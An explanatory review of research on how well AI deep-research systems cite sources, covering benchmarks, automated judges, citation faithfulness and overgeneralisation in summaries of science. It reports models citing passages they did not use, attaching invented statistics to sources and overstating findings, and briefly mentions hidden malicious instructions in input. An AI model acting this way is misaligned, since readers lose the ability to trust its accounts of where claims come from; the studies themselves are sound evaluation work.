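The rate at which cited pages supported the reports' claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42. At every setting, at least 92% of links still opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The paper attributes the fall to information overload, in which a model given many sources mixes up which fact came from which page.

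The evidence that scores fall as tool calls increase is fairly convincing, since both models show it across most of the range. The size of the fall is less certain because the paper doesn't report how many citations were tested at each setting. The scores at two tool calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 out of 14) and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6 (4 out of 5), or from larger samples. The average fall is 23 points when measured from ten tool calls instead of two. GPT-5.4 also scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. This is higher than its score at any limit above two, so chance or the choice of questions must matter a good deal. Longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

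### What counts as a failure

Some features of the scoring in *Cited but Not Verified* probably make the models look worse than they are. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Suppose a model writes one sentence about the ombradine trial, one about how common high blood pressure is and one about the drug's approval, and cites the approval notice after the last. The software tests all three sentences against the notice, and the first two probably fail. Some writers use one reference for a whole passage, so the rule is defensible, but it penalises a model that meant to cite only the last sentence.

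The judge also fails a claim if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. The paper calls the result "factual accuracy", but many of the failed claims may be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and found that 14% to 53% of claims were unsupported by the pages they cited but supported by other pages the search had returned. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 3.33 for factuality, slightly below the 3.47 for claims that their own citations supported.

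How much of each page the judge is given could matter even more. For the topic test, the software keeps only the first 5,000 characters of the page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't state whether the support test uses the same limit, but its pseudocode passes the same page content to both tests. If the limit applies to both, any claim based on a later part of a long page would count as unsupported, while the topic score would stay high because the opening of a page usually shows what it is about. The audit found this pattern of high topic scores and low support scores, so leaving out the support test's limit is a serious omission.

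The paper doesn't name the judge model. It reports that people reviewed 50 to 100 of the model's decisions to calibrate it, but not how often they agreed with it. The number of questions is also unclear. The paper gives 130, but it lists percentages such as 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7% for the share of questions on which each model produced a report with valid citations. These match 25, 29 and 5 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives them.

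### Why another benchmark reports 78% to 94%

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 systems on 100 expert-written research tasks in April and May 2025. Thirteen had a citation accuracy between 78% and 94%. The other three, all Perplexity search models, scored 39%, 49% and 74%. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this benchmark and tested newer models, so weaker models are unlikely to explain their lower scores. Differences in method probably matter more.

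In *DeepResearch Bench*, a language model extracts each statement together with the web address cited for it. If several statements cite the same address for exactly the same fact, only one stays in the test. The judge then decides whether the page gives enough evidence for the statement. The paper doesn't mention shortening the page's text. Sentences without a citation aren't counted, so the score is closer to citation precision than to recall. Onweller and colleagues apply each citation to earlier sentences too, which brings many uncited sentences into the test and makes the score more like recall.

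Precision and recall can differ widely. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found 88% precision but 65% recall in reports from AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. The same reports could therefore look well or poorly sourced, depending on which figure a study publishes.

*DeepResearch Bench* also counts the supported statements in each report. Gemini's deep research agent averaged 111, compared with 41 for OpenAI's and 31 for Perplexity's. Gemini's citation accuracy was 81% and Perplexity's was 90%, so a typical Gemini report had about 25 unsupported citations and a typical Perplexity report had three or four.

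Even audits that define citation accuracy similarly can produce very different scores for the same product. Gemini's citation accuracy was 81% in *DeepResearch Bench* and 50% in *DeepTRACE* a few months later, and Perplexity's was 90% and 58%. OpenAI's deep research agent had similar scores in both, 78% and 79%. The products may have changed between the audits, and the questions were different. Until several audit methods are tested on the same reports, a score is useful mainly for comparing systems within one study.

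*DRACO* (2026) grades research reports on 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's deep research agent, using a list of criteria written for each task. A team at Perplexity developed the benchmark with a Harvard Business School professor, according to *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard* from the school's AI Institute. Citation quality is one of four dimensions graded, alongside factual accuracy, depth and breadth of analysis, and presentation. Because this grade covers citation quality as a whole, it can't be compared directly with a percentage of supported statements.

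### How reliable the automated judges are

Each of these percentages depends on the judge, and the studies tested their judges in different ways. Gao and colleagues used a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and it matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. *DeepResearch Bench* used Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a test on 100 statements, it agreed with people on 96% of those they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. If these rates hold in general, the judge's errors hardly change the overall score. A system with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 78%, because the judge would wrongly reject 3.2% of all citations and wrongly accept 1.6%.

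The judge in *DeepTRACE* agreed less closely with human annotators, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 statements. If about half of the statements had support, they disagreed on roughly one in five. The paper names GPT-5 as the default judge, but its appendix describes the human check as a test of GPT-4. Language models are also known to favour their own output, and GPT-5's deep research agent scored best in the audit.

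People don't always agree about support either. Hirsch and colleagues asked pairs of graduate students to sort 50 sentences from AI-Q into six categories, such as "hallucination" or "insufficient citations". The students' agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The automated method matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. Sorting into six categories is harder than making a yes-or-no decision, and the method's agreement with the human labels was fairly close to the students' agreement with each other.

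A judge may also react to the mere presence of a citation. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. They gave seven models the same claims with and without a citation. On average, adding either kind of citation made the models' responses less accurate. The error rate was highest when a true claim came with a fabricated citation, rising by 3 to 22 percentage points. For GPT 5.4 mini, it rose from 17.6% to 37.3%. Journal prestige had no consistent effect.

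Some models may have detected that a citation was fake and rejected the true claim along with it. This can't be the whole explanation, because real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors in Llama 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini but increased them in two Gemma models and Phi-4.

The models in AuthorityBench had no source to read, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge behaves when it can read the cited page. It does give designers a reason to remove reference marks from a statement before the judge sees it, as Onweller and colleagues do. *DeepTRACE* can leave the marks in, but instructs the judge that it need not consider them.

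### Which agent introduces the mistake

Audits of finished reports can't show where an error came from. In many deep research systems, several AI agents divide the work. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher uses the results to write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim can change or lose its source each time one agent passes text to another.

Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the text that the agent received. A language model looks for passages in that text that support a given sentence in the output. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. If the only full support comes from passages without citations, the agent has relied on unsourced material. If the supporting passages do have citations, the agent can still err by omitting all of them or some that the sentence needs. To trace an error in the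 final report, the method starts with the orchestrator and works backwards until it finds an agent whose output fails the test.

The three systems tested held the top three places among open-source systems on the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard in May 2026. On 20 of the benchmark's tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Within AI-Q, the researcher agent made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator agent in 31%, yet the method traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. This is partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report, and partly because the method stops searching at the first failing agent it finds, so a mistake by the orchestrator can hide an earlier one.

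About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, in which the claim matched the orchestrator's input but the sourcing was missing or incomplete. The share was 99% in MS-Agent, partly because some reports cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model for every role, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, call this "synthesis hallucination" and describe it as common when a report has to follow a complex structure and the agent fills gaps in the evidence from memory.

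Agents that worked on one document at a time did much better. Of the passages that AI-Q's searcher extracted from single pages, 3.8% had problems, but 62% of its summaries of several pages had mistakes. This fits the idea that support falls as the number of sources grows, although the tasks also differed, since one was copying and the other was summarising.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. Replacing the researcher's notes with the extracted passages raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality score. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so a gain of five points could be due to chance.

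## Whether a model used the source it cites

A citation can support its claim and still be unfaithful, because the model may have answered from its training and then added a document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages for a question and the model writes its answer from them.

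Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife document would be incorrect, while citing the other would be correct but faithful only if the model took its answer from that document. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the input or look inside the model.

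### Planting words and changing facts

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The team then took a short phrase that had a citation in the answer, added it to a different passage and asked again. The model should not cite a passage just because it contains a stray phrase without context. When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else.

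The paper's claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised goes too far. The figure is the share of doctored cases in which a citation followed the planted phrase. It doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and added a control with nothing planted. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Across three Wikipedia-based datasets, the citation moved to a previously uncited passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13%. On a dataset of web text, the rate was 3%.

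The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, because their citation rate after planting is misleading on its own. After planting, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited these passages somewhere, compared with 100% without planting, because the researchers had chosen passages that were already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the same claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

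Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None post-rationalised measurably less than the original model, and one did so slightly more on one dataset. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more.

A more charitable reading is that the model cited the doctored passage, which does contain the model's words, in a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and did not check the cases by hand. The planting test shows that citations follow wording, but not that the answers came from memory.

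Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly whether an answer comes from memory. They find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. If the model repeats the original number, they count the answer as coming from memory. For example, when the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote 1967, which was faithful to the passages but false.

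| Model | Parameters | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

These rates depend on how implausible the false date is, and a model that rejects an absurd date is arguably showing good judgement. In the table, the dates were shifted by 18 to 40 years. With shifts of two to five years, the rates were 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. An earlier version of the test left the true date in passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

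In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for other answers. Automated support checkers did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues' explanation, that a model answering from memory selects a passage that agrees with it, may hold in ordinary use but not in this experiment, because the researchers had removed the true number from every passage. A careful reader would have noticed the wrong year, so the result also shows that the checkers were weak.

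### Inside the decision to cite

Changing the input doesn't reveal how a model decides to cite, so van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the computation inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran simple factual questions from the PopQA dataset twice each, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a distractor, a similar sentence about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

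After giving its answer, the model either opens a citation with a square bracket or ends the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured *d*, the model's internal score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. They then used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into the other, and calculated how much of the difference this restored:

(*d* after patching − *d* with distractor) ÷ (*d* with relevant document − *d* with distractor)

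Suppose *d* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor. If copying one component's output raises *d* from −2 to −0.5, that component restores 1.5 points of the 6-point difference, or 25%.

The components that mattered were attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. They work in roughly three stages:

1. The first MLP layer enriches the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document, and this information passes to "Uganda" in the question. The question's text is identical in both runs, yet copying the internal value at that word can switch citing on or off. The value seems to record that the name also appeared in the document.
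2. Many heads and MLP layers between layers 10 and 20 add to the signal. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but a single component typically restored only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold together before the model cites.
3. Later components, including the MLP in layer 16 and a head in layer 24, raise the score of the bracket above that of the full stop.

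Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations, and multiplying the outputs of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, amplifying the same components raised the number of correct answers with exactly the right citations from 4 to 124, out of 6,808.

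If a model's decision to cite a document depended on having taken the answer from it, the model's internal state at the answer word should strongly influence that decision. Van Dort and Heuss found that this state was not among the most decisive influences, and concluded that citing can run in parallel with answering and rely on matching names. The evidence for separate mechanisms is only suggestive, because they did not map the components that produce the answer. Amplifying the citing components also raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 55% to 64%, which hints at some overlap. In addition, the model can do the task by matching names alone, since a distractor about another country doesn't mention Uganda. Distractors that discuss Uganda without naming its capital would be a stronger test.

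It is unclear how far these findings extend to the largest models. The internal analysis covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and the fact-changing test stops at 14 billion. Planted words could still move citations in Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters but is an older model. Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, perhaps because they remember more. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion model reported the altered date, gave the date it remembered and said that the source looked wrong, which smaller models almost never did. If even larger models do this more often, their readers may at least learn of the conflict.

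Evidence on current models is less direct. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, found that 26.7% of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that hadn't appeared in its earlier searches. This shows that memory influences which sources a much larger model consults, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them when writing. The fact-changing test only requires asking a question again with edited passages, so researchers could run it on such models without access to their internals.

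### Removing a passage

Another approach is to delete a passage and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the same statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call the general problem context attribution. The simplest version, known as leave-one-out, has four steps:

1. Record the statement and the probability that the model gives it with all the passages present.
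2. Remove one passage and calculate the probability of the same statement again.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the second probability from the logarithm of the first.
4. Repeat for every passage and rank them by the size of the drop.

Suppose a model reads three passages about ombradine and writes that the drug lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo. Given all three passages, the model has a 0.60 probability of writing this statement.

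| Passage removed | Probability without it | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report | 0.06 | 2.30 |
| Approval notice | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| General article on blood pressure | 0.63 | −0.05 |

The trial report clearly matters most. The article's negative score means that it slightly distracted the model.

If we add a press release that repeats the trial result, the starting probability might still be 0.60. It is 0.57 without the report, because the model can still use the press release, and 0.58 without the press release. These drops in log probability are only 0.05 and 0.03, so the approval notice now ranks first. Removing both the report and the press release would still reduce the probability to 0.06, but leave-one-out doesn't measure this because it removes only one source at a time.

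ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages and fits a linear model that gives each passage a score. The report and the press release would split the credit almost equally, and the linear model would wrongly predict that removing either one alone would seriously harm the answer. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. The method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) instead credits a passage only for what the remaining text can't supply, so duplicates get little credit. The right choice depends on the purpose, since a reader looking for evidence would want to see both copies, but someone shortening the input could safely drop one.

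Leave-one-out also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a separate calculation for every passage. In one example, ContextCite needed 32 calculations for a text of 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves computation by using smaller models as stand-ins, although their scores match the original model's less closely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a predictor of removal effects once, after which tracing each new statement takes little computation.

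Removal tests are also poor at detecting answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than one taken from the passages, where guessing would give 50%. Leave-one-out scored 54% to 67%, and ContextCite scored 51% on the one model tested. A better method, which averaged 79%, compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without all the passages. Even so, at most 45% of the answers this comparison flagged came from memory. It detects what a model could recall, which may differ from what the model used. The 7-billion Qwen model could produce 220 of the answers without any passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

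### Training on the removal signal

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn removal into a reward for better citations. Let *r* be a statement, *C* all the text the model was given and *E* the cited sentences. The reward adds two measures:

- Necessity is log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*), the drop when the cited sentences are missing.
- Sufficiency is log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*), the change when only the cited sentences remain.

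The log *p*(*r* | *C*) terms cancel, leaving log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*). In the three-passage example, if the trial report alone gives the statement a probability of 0.55, citing it gives a reward of log(0.55 ÷ 0.06), or 2.2. When the press release is also present, citing only the report gives log(0.55 ÷ 0.57), or slightly less than zero. Citing both would give more than 2, so the reward encourages the model to cite every copy.

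The team had an 8-billion-parameter model propose ten sets of citations for each statement, kept the set with the highest reward, and trained the model on 2,000 examples to prefer the kept sets. Its citation F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the highest-reward set out of ten again after training raised it to 79.1. Because the preferred citations were often longer, the model could learn to cite more text without citing better. To prevent this, the team padded the rejected citations with random nearby sentences. Without the padding, F1 on HotpotQA was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

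GPT-4o graded these citations by whether they supported the statements, so the gains show that the removal signal improves support but don't directly show that it improves faithfulness.

### Citing documents from training

When a model answers from memory, a faithful citation would have to name the training document the answer came from. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models to do this without searching in *Cite Pretrain*. In passive indexing, each training document ends with its title. Active indexing adds artificial questions and answers that link titles to facts and facts to titles. The added text is about seven times as long as the original documents. The table shows citation precision for the 7-billion-parameter model.

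| Dataset | Documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| ELI5 | Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| SciQAG | Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| RepliQA | Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

GPT-4.1, which did not have this training, scored 23% on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and papers. The comparison is uneven because the researchers restricted their own models to titles in the collection but could not restrict GPT-4.1 this way.

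At least two-thirds of the citations were still wrong on every dataset. Some errors came from titles that sounded relevant. For example, when asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to technology, the model cited *Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure*, which did not support its answer. A version trained only on the invented documents named the right title 95% of the time when given a document's full text, but only 54% when given a question and the model's own answer.

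The invented documents provide the best evidence about faithfulness. Their facts appear nowhere else, so a model that states one correctly and names the right document has probably identified where it learned the fact. A Wikipedia fact may appear on thousands of pages, and the model may have just guessed the correct title.

### Whether faithfulness matters to a reader

One view is that a citation is good enough if the source supports the claim. A reader who opens the trial report and finds the 6 mmHg result can rely on the report, however the model came to cite it. People also write from memory and look up references afterwards, and few readers object if the references support the text. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee truth either, as the 1967 iPhone example shows. Readers can also check support themselves, but they can't see what influenced a model.

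The opposing view starts from the fact that readers rarely check every citation. Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where sources are complex and mistakes have serious consequences. Someone who checks five of a report's 50 citations and finds them sound may assume that the model also read the other 45 sources and trust those citations too. If the model wrote from memory, the five passed because its memory matched the sources, which is little reassurance about a treatment guideline that changed last month. *Cited but Unused* simulates this situation by altering passages, and some models repeated the old fact while citing a passage that contradicted it.

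Unfaithful citations can also hide how a model reached a conclusion. Suppose three trials tested ombradine and only one found a benefit. A model that remembers ombradine as beneficial and looks for a source that agrees will cite that trial. The citation supports the sentence, but the reader never learns about the other two trials. Removal tests can also reveal passages that misled a model. If a model misreads a source, a support check may find no match for the claim, while a removal test can identify the passage it misread. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked them as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

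If a reader checks a single claim in full, it is enough that the cited source supports it. Faithfulness, or whether the model used the source it cites, matters more for claims that nobody checks and for conclusions drawn from many sources. However, none of these studies measured whether systems with less faithful citations make more mistakes on new questions. None of the methods can yet show that an individual citation is faithful, but developers can test a whole system by changing facts in its sources and counting how often its answers change with them.

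## Limits lost when AI summarises scientific studies

A summary can cite the right study and draw on it faithfully yet leave out the people, dose or period to which the finding applies. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often language models broaden findings in this way. They compared the conclusions in 4,900 summaries from ten models with those in the original scientific texts.

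The texts were 200 abstracts and 100 full-length articles. Half of the abstracts came from general medical journals, such as The Lancet, and half from journals that cover many fields, such as Nature and Science. The full-length articles all reported clinical studies, and each had a matching expert summary in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results aren't a reliable guide to current systems.

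### Three kinds of broadening

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes. The first is a change to a generic statement, which describes a whole category without a word such as "some" or a figure such as "75%". The second is a change from past to present tense, which turns what happened in a sample into something that happens in general. The third is a change from description to advice. The table paraphrases one example of each.

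| Change | Original abstract | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| To a generic statement | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after hip or knee replacement. |
| Past to present | Among women who had had gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. | For these women, every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk. |
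| Description to advice | The findings have immediate implications for government communicators. | Government communicators should consider using more formal designs. |

In the second example, "was associated with" also became "lowers", which turns a correlation into a causal claim. The coding has no category for this change, although it probably matters more than the change in tense to someone deciding what to do.

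Two researchers labelled a text "generalised" if its conclusions contained any of the three kinds of statement, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher relabelled 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95).

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The next table shows how many more summaries than abstracts had one, for each of three prompts. The first was only a request for a summary, the second included an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

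| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The paper's headline figure is that the worst models, ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. This understates the problem in one respect, because the cases include abstracts whose conclusions were already general, which a summary can't broaden. Only 80 of the abstracts had restricted conclusions, and Llama broadened 73 of them when asked to avoid inaccuracies.

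Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all models given this request, the odds of a generalised conclusion roughly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who can't avoid thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%.

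For the full-length articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as nearly five times as likely, but the ratio of probabilities is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI figure at about 68%, a little over twice as likely. The ratio also averages over models that differed widely, as the paper's regression coefficients imply odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

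### When a present-tense sentence is a mistake

A general statement in the present tense can be correct. "Statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events" is supported by many trials, and patients want to know what a drug does now, not only what it did to the people in a study. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, but they used the original text as their standard, reasoning that someone who asks for a summary hasn't asked for a broader conclusion. They did not judge whether any conclusion was justified.

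That is a fair standard for summaries, but the coding applies it through grammar. Consider two sentences about ombradine, the imaginary blood pressure drug:

- "In adults aged 40 to 60 with mildly high blood pressure, 10 mg of ombradine a day lowers systolic pressure over twelve weeks."
- "Ombradine was effective."

The first keeps almost every limit of the trial but counts as generalised because it is in the present tense. The second counts as restricted, although it keeps none of them. One of the paper's own examples has the same problem. An abstract reported that bariatric surgery was associated with less cancer among adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek's summary kept the population and the comparison but changed "was" to "is", and the researchers coded it as an overgeneralisation.

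The headline rates seem to depend almost entirely on tense. The paper breaks down the changes for eight combinations of model and request, covering four older models. In all eight, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This follows from the definitions, since generic statements are in the present tense and advice normally is too. A summary that drops a dose or an age range doesn't add to the total unless its tense also changes.

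Tense complicates the comparison with human writers. Leading medical journals often prefer the past tense, and if Journal Watch does too, house style may explain part of the gap. One proposed remedy is a hidden instruction that makes models summarise results in the past tense, but this would improve the score without restoring omitted details such as doses and age ranges.

The tense of a conclusion can affect how broadly readers apply it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared in a generic, a past-tense or a hedged version. On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", readers rated past-tense versions an average of 0.36 points lower than generic ones. However, laypeople read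 even the past-tense versions more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so changing the tense doesn't reliably show the public how broadly a finding applies. The experiment didn't test explicit limits, such as an age range, which might work better.

In the same study, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable than laypeople did. When asked for the best way to report a significant result with a medium effect, 64% of the people who chose an option preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording in 26 of 50 trials, and DeepSeek chose it in two. So not all models prefer unqualified statements, but such a preference could explain why some models write so many.

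### Overgeneralisation in 2026 systems

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2025 experiment on 2026 models. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from long reports based on many sources. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but, as a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

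The method extracts the main conclusions from a report and has two AI agents search the cited documents. One looks for evidence that supports each conclusion, and the other for anything that qualifies or contradicts it. Software groups their findings by topic so that an automated judge can compare evidence on the same topic. The judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and a score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing.

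On the largest of four question sets, the share of conclusions with material smoothing was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini's deep research agent. Claude models were the most careful in the 2025 experiment but did worse than OpenAI's models here. The two studies measure different things, so this doesn't show that Claude has got worse.

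Singha Roy and colleagues describe lost limits as one of three common patterns. In one report, a system wrote that models based on self-attention, a way of relating the parts of an input to each other, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The sources showed these advantages only in particular comparisons. The other two patterns are combining separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested, and using conclusive phrases such as "definitively proves". The percentages cover all three patterns, so they don't measure lost limits alone.

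The scores also depend on a fairly subjective judgement. Two people who scored the same 73 conclusions gave identical scores 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. One of them agreed with the automated judge on 62% of the conclusions it had marked as materially smoothed. The scores are more useful for comparing systems than as exact error rates.

To test ways of reducing the problem, the researchers had two models write their reports again, giving them instructions to match claims to the evidence, the full text of the cited documents, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions with material smoothing.

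| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29 | 61 |
| Web search with instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents with instructions | 12 | 25 |

With web search, Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, both working mostly from the short extracts in search results. An instruction to respect limits can't do much if those limits aren't in the text the model receives, which would explain why the combination worked best. This may also help explain why the 2025 result was so different, although the abstracts in that experiment contained the limits the models removed. The wording of the request, the task and the models all changed between the two studies, so we can't tell which of these changes made the difference.

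### Papers that are too broad before AI reads them

A model can pass on an overgeneralisation by reproducing a paper's conclusion exactly. In the 2025 experiment, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals already had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 medical ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralise from scientific writing in their training data.

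Limits are often lost in research on AI itself. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of these papers' abstracts state conclusions about "AI" or a similarly broad class rather than the models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of such a claim rose by 23% with each year of publication.

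When a study tests an AI model, the missing limit is usually the model version and its settings. In a hypothetical case that Gringras and Salahshoor describe, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A language model that summarises the abstract accurately will repeat the claim. It would have to find the limit in the full paper, which often omits it. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on.

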